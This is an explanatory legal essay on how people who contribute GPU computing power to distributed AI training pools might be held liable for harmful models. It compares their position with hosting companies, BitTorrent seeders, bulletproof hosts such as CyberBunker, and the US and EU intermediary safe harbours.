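# Liability of people who contribute computing power to training harmful AI models

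## Training pools and the ways a person can be held responsible

A training pool is a group of separately owned machines that train one AI model together over the internet. The owners are mostly strangers to one another. Each installs a program that lends a graphics processor, or GPU (the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI), to a training run that somebody else set up. Suppose one owner leaves the program running for a month, the run finishes, and a person on another continent uses the model to commit a crime. No court seems to have decided what the GPU's owner is liable for in such a case. Any answer therefore rests on the general rules about liability for harm that others helped cause, and on analogy with earlier groups who provided infrastructure: hosting companies, people who share files through BitTorrent, operators of relays in the Tor anonymity network, blockchain participants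 and cloud providers.

### Who does what in a pool

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a pool that the startup Pluralis Research ran for 40 days. Contributors supplied 330 nodes, most of them consumer GPUs on internet connections, and with some machines of the company's own they trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Pluralis held another run, a systems test, in September 2026, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*

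Joining requires little. Pluralis' *Requirements* lists a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a fast connection, an open network port and a token from a free account at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The token is used "for identity only". The program also asks for an email address, but the newcomer may leave it blank, according to Pluralis' *Quick Start*. After that, the contributor has little to decide except when to stop. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the company's server assigns the machine one part of the model, and the program downloads that part and starts work.

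Four roles matter for responsibility, and one person can hold several. A contributor lends a GPU to a training run that someone else set up. A coordinator designs the run, admits contributors and assigns their work. A releaser publishes the finished model or sells access to it. A user applies the model to some purpose, good or bad.

People who build pools often describe them as decentralised, which can make the coordinator hard to see. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the word only for training without a central coordinating body, and found that no protocol had yet become fully decentralised. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity "owns or orchestrates the cluster", but also that the run "was not decentralized", because it needed Pluralis's own machines. A company server also admitted each newcomer, so the run had a coordinator in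 the ordinary sense of the word. A pool can have a coordinator and still be permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without being individually selected. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a model of 72 billion parameters, contrasts its open admission with earlier runs that took only approved contributors. Its makers then published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, under an open licence, after which nobody can recall the model.

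People lent their computers to strangers' projects before training pools existed. Kryś and colleagues give the example of Folding@home, which pooled about 280,000 volunteered GPUs at its peak. But Folding@home produced scientific results, while a training pool produces a model that other people can use as they like.

Legal writing on AI has no ready category for people who contribute computing power. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to American criminal law, sorts the people around a model into users, creators, operators and integrators. A creator decides which data to train on and how to tune the result. An operator does the same and also runs the service through which users reach the model, while an integrator builds someone else's model into its own service. The coordinator of a training pool is a creator, but a contributor helps to make the model without choosing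 the data or the tuning.

### What makes a model harmful

People call a model harmful for different reasons, and the reason fixes the moment at which the wrong occurs.

Some models are illegal in themselves. The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "for use for creating" images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum of five years in prison. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but this offence did not take effect then, and the official text still marked it as prospective in July. The government's factsheet on the Act says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery, not AI developers in general. A person who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was has a defence to possession and supply but not to making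 or adapting, which matters for anyone who takes part in training. Similar offences now cover tools that fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them.

Other models are lawful to own but were trained on data their makers had no right to copy or hold. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright in AI training, says liability arises from acquiring and copying the data, so changing the model's outputs afterwards generally cannot cure it. A US court reasoned similarly in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, finding that later buying a book it had taken from the internet did not absolve the company (*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, 2026). The wrong is complete before anyone releases the model, and some of the copying may happen while contributors' machines are running.

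In the opening example, the model and its data may both be lawful. A user does harm with an ordinary model and is responsible for it much as if no AI had been involved. The contributor finished their work before the user did anything wrong and, like everyone else further back in the chain, is responsible only if some rule connects them to the user's act.

### Criminal law, civil law and the state of mind

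In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, an injured person sues, usually for money or a court order to stop the harmful conduct, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. One event can lead to both, as when a drunk driver goes to prison and also has to pay the victim's family.

Criminal and civil law differ most in the state of mind they require. Just Security explains that most American criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning aware of the facts that made the conduct a crime but not necessarily of the law against it. Some statutes, such as those on copyright and export control, require wilfulness, so the prosecutor must also show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Deliberately avoiding the facts (wilful blindness) can count as knowledge. Recklessness,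 the conscious disregard of a serious risk, is a lower standard than knowledge. In *People v. Knoller* a California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour; she had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. Crimes that require no guilty mind are rare. Civil law often requires only carelessness, and sometimes no fault at all, so a person can be safe from prosecution and still lose a lawsuit.

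State of mind matters especially for contributors, because their outward act hardly varies. A person who lends a GPU to train a homework tutor and a person who lends one to train an abuse-image generator may install similar software, open the same port and pay the same electricity bill. They differ in what they knew and wanted. Matthew Galeotti, acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, made a similar distinction in an August 2025 speech quoted by Just Security, saying that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said the same of people who contribute code to open-source projects without intending to assist a crime. The speech concerned digital assets and does not bind courts, but lending computing power to a shared project closely resembles contributing code to one.

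### The routes to responsibility

A person is primarily liable for a wrong they commit themselves, as a burglar is for a burglary. A contributor would be primarily liable only if a court treated lending a GPU as making the illegal model or copying the infringing data.

People can also act jointly. If one person cuts the lock of a bicycle and another rides it away by agreement, both have stolen it. In civil law, joint wrongdoers often face joint and several liability, which lets the victim make any one of them pay the whole loss and leaves that person to recover from the others. Applied to a pool, the rule would be harsh, since a victim would naturally pick the contributor with savings and a known address. It would also be hard to work out afterwards who owed what, since contributors come and go. In the Pluralis run, there were 669 joins and 607 departures. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility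 Flows* (2026) raises this problem for a chain of only four companies, which supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. It draws its remedy from American rules on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributing party is liable for a share unless it proves otherwise.

Secondary liability is responsibility for helping, encouraging or profiting from another person's wrong. Its best-known form is aiding and abetting. A friend who holds the ladder for a burglar aids the burglary, but the shop that sold the ladder a year earlier does not. American criminal law generally requires that the helper act with the purpose of making the crime succeed. For civil claims, the leading statement is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under a terrorism statute in which the justices drew on older common law and looked for "conscious, voluntary, and culpable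 participation in another's wrongdoing". Someone must have committed a wrongful act, and the helper must have been generally aware of having a role in it and have knowingly given substantial assistance. The court weighs knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. Delivering mail that happens to help criminals is not enough. By analogy, a claimant who sued the owner of one GPU among 330 would need strong evidence of what that owner knew.

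Vicarious liability makes one party responsible for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. A pizza company pays when its driver knocks down a pedestrian on a delivery, even if the company did nothing wrong. In American copyright law, a defendant who profits directly from an infringement, and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, can be liable without knowing of the infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. This bears on a training pool's coordinators, who admit people and assign their work, more than on its contributors, who supervise nobody.

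Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone who was owed that care. For example, a shopkeeper may be negligent if he mops the floor, puts out no warning sign, and a customer slips and is hurt. A negligence claim against a contributor would probably fail for lack of a duty of care, because courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, and the contributor never had any dealings with the victim.

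Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate someone burned by its faulty kettle, however careful the factory was. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to the makers of defective software and components. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A company that releases a pool's model easily fits that description. A contributor would fit it only if a few weeks of computation counted as a component.

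A regulator can penalise someone for breaching a duty before anyone suffers harm. For example, a restaurant that never registers its kitchen can be fined even if no customer falls ill. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes duties of this type on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks. Another is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a business to verify a customer's identity before or while serving them, as a bank does when it asks for a passport. Kryś and colleagues want such checks on buyers of computing power, to catch developers who split a large training run among several providers to escape oversight. In 2025 they judged that work on these checks was moving too slowly.

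Courts can also give orders to people who are not at fault. For example, a judge can order a bank to freeze a suspected fraudster's account, and the bank commits a wrong of its own if it ignores the order. A judge could in principle order a contributor to disconnect a machine or preserve its logs.

Some statutes instead protect intermediaries from liability. A safe harbour does so if the intermediary meets set conditions. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers one to online service providers that, among other things, adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the scheme is optional, so a provider that stays outside it loses a defence but is not liable for that reason alone. Other protections cover the mere conduit, an intermediary that only transmits other people's data and neither selects nor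 alters it. The British offence on abuse-image generators has a mere-conduit exemption for internet service providers. This exemption fits contributors of computing power poorly, because a GPU's purpose in a training run is to alter data.

### Five facts for comparing cases

Under all these routes to liability, the outcome tends to depend on what the person knew, what they could control, whether they tailored their service to the wrongdoing, whether they were paid, and whether anyone can identify them.

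Contributors can know a fair amount about a training run when they join. Pluralis, for example, named its dataset and ran a public dashboard. But nobody joining a general-purpose run can know what a stranger will later do with the model, and this uncertainty matters most when the harm comes from misuse.

The usual argument against putting the burden on one party is about control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that giving one party every duty makes it responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control, and *Law at the Speed of AI* would make whoever controls the part that failed liable for the failure. Contributors control their own machines and can switch them off. In the Pluralis run, no contributor held the complete model, though in other designs each holds a full copy.

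Tailoring a service to an illegal use is evidence that the provider intended that use. American prosecutors won convictions against executives of Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose staff rewrote prostitution adverts to disguise them. They dropped their case against FedEx, which they had accused of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, and which gave those customers the same service as everyone else. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited one branch of secondary copyright liability to defendants who induce infringement or tailor a service to it. Arithmetic is about as generic a service as exists, but that is a poor excuse for a contributor who joins a training run whose declared purpose is to produce abuse images.

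Payment bears directly on vicarious liability and is also a sign of motive. The form of payment matters too. An appeals court held that an internet provider charging a flat monthly fee did not profit directly from its subscribers' piracy. Pluralis awards contributors points for the computing they do and for staying connected. Avraham and colleagues also hope that the value of a trained model will stay with the contributors who created it, and a contributor with a stake in the model would look more like a partner than a volunteer.

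A contributor can be liable without being identified, but in practice a victim can sue only people they can identify. Pluralis has an account name and perhaps an email address for each contributor, and other machines in the pool must be able to reach the contributor's machine over the internet. An account name can be false, but a home internet address can usually be traced through the provider to a paying subscriber. If the coordinator has disappeared or has no money, people traced this way may be the only defendants left.

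## Hosting companies and the first safe harbours, 1996 to 2026

A hosting company rents out space on internet-connected computers to customers who use it for websites, shops and forums. Like a GPU contributor, it supplies computing capacity that others decide how to use. Between 1996 and 2000, legislators in the United States and the European Union decided that such intermediaries should generally not be liable for their customers' wrongs. Most disputes since then have been about how much a host can know, and how closely it can work with a customer, before it loses that protection.

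### Section 230 and its exceptions

In 1995 a New York court let a securities firm sue Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that did not moderate would have been safer. Congress removed this penalty on moderation a year later with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the U.S. Code still titles *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

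Under the central rule, nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. The term covers any service that gives several users access to a server, including hosting companies, social networks and public libraries. A second rule protects providers who remove objectionable material in good faith.

A company keeps this protection even when it knows about the harmful content. Kenneth Zeran complained to America Online that someone was posting offensive advertisements with his telephone number on them, and sued when the company was slow to act. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that section 230 protected the company even after his complaints. The protection does not cover anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

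Section 230 is no defence to a federal criminal charge, a copyright claim or a claim under the federal statute on the privacy of communications. In 2018 Congress added exceptions for certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and declared that it had never meant the section to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution. Otherwise, state law applies only where it is consistent with the section.

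These exceptions cover much of what could go wrong with a model. Section 230 would not protect a contributor if federal prosecutors brought charges over an abuse-image generator, or if an author sued over copied books. It might protect the contributor against a state-law claim, such as a defamation suit over a chatbot's output. But a court could find that a person who helped train the model is partly responsible for developing what it produces.

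### Four protected functions in copyright law

Copyright claims fall under a different arrangement, section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 added. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), Congress worried that crippling damages for copyright infringement would stifle investment in the internet, so it limited service providers' liability in exchange for their cooperation with copyright owners. Section 512 covers four functions, each with its own conditions, and a company that does not meet the conditions for one may still meet those for another.

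| Function | What the protection covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Carrying material between other people, with brief automatic storage on the way | Starting the transmission, choosing the material or its recipients, altering the content, or keeping an accessible copy longer than necessary |
| Caching | Temporary automatic copies that speed up delivery to later users | Altering the material, ignoring the source site's rules on updates or passwords, or keeping a copy up after notice that the source has taken the original down |
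| Storage | Material that users place on the provider's system | Failing to remove material quickly after learning of the infringement or receiving a valid notice, or profiting directly from infringement that the provider can control |
| Links and search | Sending users to a place that holds infringing material | The same failures as for storage, applied to the link |

A provider of any of these functions must also have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. This condition was behind the long dispute between Sony and the internet provider Cox.

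Congress created a notice-and-takedown procedure for storage, the function closest to ordinary hosting. The host registers an agent with the Copyright Office. A copyright owner sends the agent a signed notice identifying the work and the location of the copy. The host removes the copy and tells the customer, who may send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury. If the owner does not then go to court, the host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice owes damages to those harmed by the misrepresentation.

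The procedure spares the host from judging who is right and does much to establish what the host knew. A notice that leaves out something essential, such as the location of the copy, does not count as evidence of knowledge. The host need not monitor its service or look for infringement, but it cannot claim ignorance if it was aware of facts that made the infringement apparent.

A court can still order a host that meets every condition to close a particular customer's account, and a copyright owner who has prepared a takedown notice can obtain a subpoena that compels the host to identify a customer accused of infringement.

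Notice and takedown works only if the host can delete the material. A contributor who received a notice during a training run could erase the local data and disconnect the machine, but the work the machine had already done would remain in the model. Only the coordinator, or whoever holds the finished weights, could do anything about that.

### The European version

The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected conduits, caches and hosts from liability for all kinds of illegality. The Digital Services Act of 2022 builds on that directive and preserves its main structures (Keller and Barata, *Digital Services Act*). In the Act's final text (Council of the European Union, 2022), the exemptions apply to any type of liability for any type of illegal content, so a host can rely on them in a criminal prosecution as well as a copyright suit.

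Article 4 protects a mere conduit that neither starts the transmission nor chooses who receives it. Article 5 protects temporary copies on terms close to the American ones. Article 6 protects a host from punishment if it has no actual knowledge of the illegal activity or content. To be protected from damages as well, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of the illegality keeps its protection if it quickly removes the material or blocks access to it.

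The preamble states that a provider does not acquire knowledge merely by being aware, in general, that people also store illegal content on its service. A notice can give the provider knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent business to recognise the problem. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor customers. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection because it investigates in good faith, which avoids the problem Prodigy faced in New York.

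A host loses protection for a customer who acts under its authority or control. A contributor would seldom lose protection this way, because in a training pool the coordinator directs the contributor. A host also loses protection if it deliberately collaborates in illegal activity, for example if its main purpose is to facilitate such activity and it makes that plain. Offering encryption or anonymity is not enough by itself. By the same reasoning, a pool that lets people join anonymously would not look criminal for that reason alone.

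A provider outside these exemptions loses only a defence, as in American copyright law. Its liability then depends on national law or other EU rules.

### How European courts judge knowledge

The Court of Justice of the European Union added the condition that a host must stay neutral. It developed the distinction between neutral and active intermediaries in cases about Google's advertising service and eBay, as *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* recounts. A host can charge a fee and remain neutral, but it may lose its neutrality if it helps a seller present or promote an offer, because it then knows about the offer or has some control over it.

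In *YouTube and Cyando* (June 2021), the same court considered claims against two quite different businesses. A music producer had sued YouTube over users' uploads of recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman. The publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran the file-hosting service Uploaded, over medical textbooks. Uploaded gave users download links that could be shared on other sites, and it paid uploaders according to how often people downloaded their files.

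The judges first considered whether the platforms had themselves infringed copyright by making the works available to the public. They held that an operator does so only if it contributes to the illegal sharing beyond providing the platform. This is the case if it learns of a specific illegal file and leaves it up, or if it knows or ought to know in general terms that users are sharing protected works illegally and fails to take the technical measures a diligent operator would take. It is also the case if the operator chooses the illegal content, supplies tools meant for illegal sharing or knowingly promotes such sharing. A business model that encourages illegal sharing can be evidence of promotion.

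The court applied a stricter test of knowledge to the hosting exemption. It held that an operator loses the exemption only if it knows of specific illegal acts, and that automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations do not give it that knowledge. The court left the German courts to apply these tests to the two companies.

General awareness therefore mattered only to whether an operator itself infringed copyright. An operator that knew its service was full of piracy and did nothing about it could infringe. The condition of doing nothing is important for contributors because YouTube could install filters, while someone who lends a GPU has little to install and can only stop contributing.

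### CyberBunker

The German CyberBunker case concerned a "bulletproof host", a company that sought the customers other hosts refused and kept them online despite complaints. The group behind it ran a data centre in a former NATO bunker from 2013 until a police raid in September 2019. Customers needed only an email address, and over 90 per cent of the rent arrived in Bitcoin. The group promised to keep them online "no matter what", except in cases of child abuse material or terrorism. It left about 80 per cent of abuse reports unread. Staff answered some of the others with false assurances that the abuse would stop, while offering the customer a new internet address or a paid "stealth service".

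One customer ran a darknet market that became the second-largest of its kind in the world. The judges counted 239,617 drug offences on that market alone. Its operators paid up to €3,735 a month for hosting in the bunker.

In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted eight people of membership in a criminal organisation. Their sentences ranged from one year, suspended, to five years and nine months. The court acquitted them of aiding the customers' crimes, and the prosecutors appealed. Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2023), upheld both the convictions and the acquittals, confirming the trial court's narrow view of aiding.

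Under German criminal law, a helper must intend both to help and for the main crime to happen. The helper need not know the details but must recognise the essential nature of the crime, or at least accept that a crime of that nature might happen. The defendants had accepted that some customers were probably committing some offence, which was too vague to meet this requirement. They learned of particular markets only after the charged offences were over. The leader, for instance, found out about a cannabis market on 26 August 2014, two days after the last sale in the indictment. He went on hosting it, but learning of a crime later does not make earlier help criminal.

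Prosecutors had hoped for a looser test for online crime. The court refused and left that choice to the legislature, which had already made operating a criminal trading platform an offence from October 2021. In *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*, the criminal lawyer Safferling (2023) reads the judgment as confirming settled law.

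According to the BGH, a host who keeps a site running after learning of a specific crime on it aids that crime. Doing this, as the group had promised its customers, was an essential part of its plan. The group's purpose therefore included committing offences, and anyone who joined with knowledge of the plan was a member. The bookkeeper, who was the leader's partner, was sentenced to three years, although the judges found no proof that she had known of any individual crime.

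The hosting exemption did not protect the group either. Its storage service was inseparable from hiding customers from the authorities, which is far from neutral, and its plan centred on crimes that it would knowingly continue to support. The court also regarded all the data centre's equipment as instruments of the offence, so the equipment could be confiscated.

Under German law, a criminal organisation needs some lasting structure and a common interest beyond each member's wish to earn money. The court found such an interest in the operation's scale and secrecy and in a shared belief in an internet beyond the state's reach. A person who joins a public training run for a month, never speaks to the other participants and has no say in the plan would rarely meet this definition. Members of a standing pool who had agreed to train any model, whatever they learned about its purpose, would come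 much closer.

Investigators opened 227 follow-up proceedings against the bunker's customers but had to drop most because they had no leads to the customers' identities, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the blogger Dissent (2021) in *Darknet operators of "cyber bunker" convicted and sentenced in Germany*.

### Suppliers far from the harm: *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*

American law reached a comparable position through civil claims. In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. In the *Taamneh* case, relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising funds on their platforms, that they recommended its material to likely sympathisers, and that they earned money from advertisements beside it.

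Congress had directed courts in such cases to *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals decision about a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. His partner had for years kept the accounts and handled correspondence for his trade in stolen goods. The court held her liable for the killing, though she knew nothing of it, because violence was a foreseeable result of the enterprise she helped. The Supreme Court took its test of knowing and substantial assistance from *Halberstam*. Courts judge whether assistance was substantial by six factors: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted.

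The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. The family had adequately alleged that the Islamic State committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some part in its activities. But helping an organisation in general was not enough without culpable participation in the attack itself. Nobody alleged that the attackers had planned it on the platforms, the recommendation systems treated all content alike, and the companies dealt with the group at arm's length, as they did with most users. The complaint was essentially that the companies had failed to remove the group from their platforms, and the justices found no duty to do so. Otherwise, they reasoned, the companies would be liable for every attack the group committed anywhere. The justices left room for cases in which someone's help is so systematic and intentional that it amounts to aiding every act of an enterprise.

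The court used the same reasoning in a companion case against Google and so avoided deciding how far section 230 protects recommendations (*Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, Transnational Litigation Blog).

Much of the reasoning in Twitter v. Taamneh would help a contributor. One GPU is a small share of a large run, and its owner has usually never met the eventual wrongdoer. But a contributor would find it harder to use the companies' best argument, that the plaintiffs were complaining about inaction, because a contributor picks a particular project and works on it, sometimes for weeks, while Twitter opened a general service and failed to exclude someone. If the project is openly meant for crime, both the active nature of the help and its length count against the contributor.

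*Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied the reasoning further along a supply chain. Mexico sued seven American gun makers over the violence of its drug cartels, which get most of their weapons from the United States. A 2005 federal statute bars most suits against gun makers for crimes that others commit with their guns, but not where the maker knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done this by aiding dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. It alleged that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling illegally, imposed no controls on their distributors, and designed and advertised some guns to appeal to cartel members.

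The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that a merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not pointed to specific illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, so a charge as broad as Mexico's required pervasive and systematic help. The makers sold mostly through independent distributors and gave the bad dealers no special treatment. Failing to police those dealers was mere inaction, and the guns that supposedly appealed to cartels also appealed to many lawful buyers.

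That last point is probably the most useful one for someone who helps train a general-purpose model, since almost everyone now expects some people to misuse any capable model. It would not help a supplier that adapts to the misuse. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold morphine to a small-town doctor for several years, at bulk discounts and in amounts no ordinary practice could use.

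### Sanctions on bulletproof hosts

Governments can also sanction hosts like CyberBunker without having to prove intent. In February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, for supplying the ransomware group LockBit. According to the US Treasury, Canadian police searching a LockBit affiliate's premises had found a laptop connected to an internet address that Zservers had sublet. The Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, in July, and the three governments jointly sanctioned a third, Media Land, in November.

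A sanction of this kind is an administrative decision and takes effect without a trial. It freezes any assets within reach and forbids people in the sanctioning country to do business with the target. The American order on cyberattacks covers anyone who has materially assisted the attacks or supplied goods or services in support of them, and it does not require proof that the supplier knew of a particular attack. British ministers need reasonable grounds to suspect involvement. The CyberBunker group was acquitted of aiding for lack of concrete knowledge, but that lack would probably not have protected it from sanctions. The target can ask for removal from the list or challenge the decision in court, but only after the damage to its business has begun.

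The measures have practical limits. Russian hosts with Russian customers can operate without Western banks, and Aeza moved some of its internet addresses to a British company after it was listed. The Treasury listed the British company in November.

So far governments have aimed these measures at businesses that allegedly served criminals on purpose, and a hobbyist with one GPU is an unlikely target. Contributors are more at risk of being penalised for dealing with someone under sanctions. American authorities can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations without showing fault, so a person in the United States who lends a GPU to a training run could face one if its coordinator is on the list, even if the model is harmless and the contributor had never heard of the sanctions.

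## BitTorrent seeders and their internet providers, 2003 to 2026

Lawsuits against people who share files through BitTorrent are the closest precedent for cases against people who pool computing power to train a model. Each file sharer takes part in the copying directly, unlike a host or platform, but supplies only a little of it. Courts have held that a subscriber who uploads part of a film can owe the copyright owner damages, but that the internet provider that carried the upload does not, even if it knew of many like it.

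### How a swarm shares a file

The programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 to distribute large files without a central server. Whoever first offers a file creates a small "torrent" that lists the file's pieces, with a checksum for each. Other people open the torrent in a BitTorrent program, which connects them to a swarm, the group of computers that have or want the file. The program downloads different pieces from different computers, checks each piece against its checksum and puts the file together. A seeder is someone who has the complete file and keeps uploading it.

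Members upload while they are still downloading. Zühlsdorff's *Die Haftung der Teilnehmer von Internet-Tauschbörsen für das Bereitstellen von Werkfragmenten* describes how the program offers each piece to others as soon as it arrives. The program also sends data mainly to the members that send the most back, so a member who uploads nothing tends to download slowly. A skilled user can alter the program to stop uploading, but if too many people did so, the swarm would stop working.

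The pieces are often only a few hundred kilobytes. Zühlsdorff calculates that a 512-kilobyte piece of the Doors' "Light My Fire", in a high-quality format, would last almost five seconds if it could be played. In practice, most pieces cannot be played, and a fragment of a compressed archive or a computer program is useless alone. Defendants could therefore argue that a person who had uploaded only meaningless fragments of data had not shared anybody's film.

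### Joint perpetrators: *Konferenz der Tiere*

For a while, some German courts held that uploading fragments of a film over BitTorrent was not enough to make someone liable. The regional court in Frankenthal required a film company to prove that the particular fragments a defendant had uploaded contained a protected part of the film. Hardly any claimant could prove this. Without that proof, the fragments counted as what lawyers came to call "data rubbish".

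The Federal Court of Justice rejected this approach in December 2017, in a case about the animated film *Konferenz der Tiere*. One ground was that German law gives film producers their own right, separate from the author's copyright, to protect their investment. That investment went into every part of the film, so using even a tiny part infringes the right. According to Nordemann (2021), in *Copyright case law of the German Bundesgerichtshof 2015*, the court based its decision on the other ground, that the uploader was liable as a joint perpetrator with everyone else who had supplied fragments of the film.

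Zühlsdorff explains that the uploader contributes by supplying fragments, and that it does not matter whether these play on their own, because each is suited to and meant for assembly into a working file. The members of a file-sharing network divide the labour, so a court must look at the combined effect of what they do, which is to deliver a complete copy.

Joint perpetrators must also cooperate knowingly and willingly. The court found that members of a swarm do so even though they are anonymous to one another and most join to get a film rather than share one. Anyone who uses these programs knows, without any expertise, that downloading involves uploading, and accepts it. German civil law takes its concept of joint perpetration from criminal law, where such acceptance is enough.

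The ruling made claims much easier to prove. The film company now has to show only that somebody was offering a complete version of the film around the time the defendant's connection was offering pieces of that version.

Some German lawyers had objected to this theory before the court adopted it. They argued that strangers who never communicate have no common plan, and that some users do not realise they are uploading. Zühlsdorff answers that a plan can be tacit and that it is enough to know that others are taking part. Most programs display an upload speed, and a user who still failed to notice would at least be negligent, which is enough for damages under German copyright law. A court can order a user to stop even without fault.

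Joint perpetrators are jointly and severally liable, so the owner may collect the whole loss from any of them, but only once. Zühlsdorff shows how this limit can fail. German courts usually estimate the loss as a licence fee. They value the work at between €0.50 and €300 and multiply that by up to 400 to represent other people's access to it. Suppose ten people each supply a tenth of a film and an eleventh downloads it, so that at most eleven copies exist. An owner who sued each of them separately for 400 times the film's value could recover the value of 4,400 copies, because no defendant knows what the others have paid. Some courts have since tried to correct for this when they calculate damages.

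Much of this reasoning would carry over to a training pool. A contributor's machine sends out intermediate results that are useless alone and exist only to be combined with other people's. Contributors rarely know one another, but they all know that others are doing the rest of the work. A pool also divides labour more thoroughly than a swarm does.

Seeders and contributors of computing power differ mainly in what they accept. Someone who shares a named film knows which film it is and, nearly always, that the producer has not allowed it. A contributor to a general-purpose training run accepts that a model will exist, which is not wrong in itself. Whether the run also infringes copyright depends on facts the contributor may not know, such as where the coordinator obtained its books. A contributor to a run with an openly illegal aim accepts the forbidden result, much as knowledge of a specific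 crime was decisive in the CyberBunker case.

### *Mircom* and automatic uploading

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result more directly in June 2021. Mircom held rights in many pornographic films made by eight American and Canadian companies. It asked Telenet, a Belgian internet provider that nobody accused of infringement, to identify the customers behind several thousand internet addresses that had allegedly shared the films, and Telenet refused, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

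The Belgian court asked whether uploading pieces that are unusable in themselves counts as making a film available to the public, which only the rights holder may do. According to Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on copyright infringement*, the Court of Justice answered that it does, because any member of the network can easily rebuild the original file from pieces that several others supply. A person who never obtained the whole file can therefore still make available the pieces they have. The judges did not require a minimum number of pieces.

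The CJEU also held that the program's automatic uploading was irrelevant, but only if the user had actively chosen the software after being duly informed of its characteristics, according to Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in C-597/19 Mircom*. The German court had assumed that everybody knows how these programs work.

Under the European ruling, each uploader infringes individually, so courts do not need a theory of joint perpetration. The court reasoned that each user makes available the file containing the work. Zühlsdorff thinks this goes too far, because an unplayable fragment does not contain any of the work. On that view, the German court's approach describes what happens more accurately, since the harm comes from the group.

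Mircom did not distribute the films it had rights in and earned its money by claiming damages. The CJEU held that such a company may in principle use the usual legal means of enforcement, including asking internet providers for customers' names. A similar company could buy claims over training data and seek damages from people who contributed computing power.

The program that a training pool contributor runs also works automatically, so the condition about informed users matters there too. If the coordinator explains at sign-up what the program does and which data it uses, the contributor can hardly claim ignorance later. Explaining this is good practice, but it would also make the contributor easier to hold responsible.

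### Who was at the keyboard?

An IP address identifies the subscriber who pays for the connection, who may not be the person who shared the film. German courts presume that the subscriber was the uploader if nobody else could use the connection at the time. A subscriber who says that others had access must make reasonable enquiries, name those people, and explain why one of them may have done it. A theoretical possibility is not enough.

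The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) has worked out the details in cases about families. marken.legal's *Filesharing case law in the course of time* lists more than a dozen of its rulings. Parents need not monitor a child whom they have told not to share files, unless they have concrete grounds for suspicion. If they know that their child did it, though, they must name the child in court or be liable themselves. Spouses need not search each other's computers. In one case the defendant's wife testified that she had not shared the film. The trial judges were no more inclined to believe her than him, so the claimant had not proved who shared it. The Bundesgerichtshof (2016) upheld the result.

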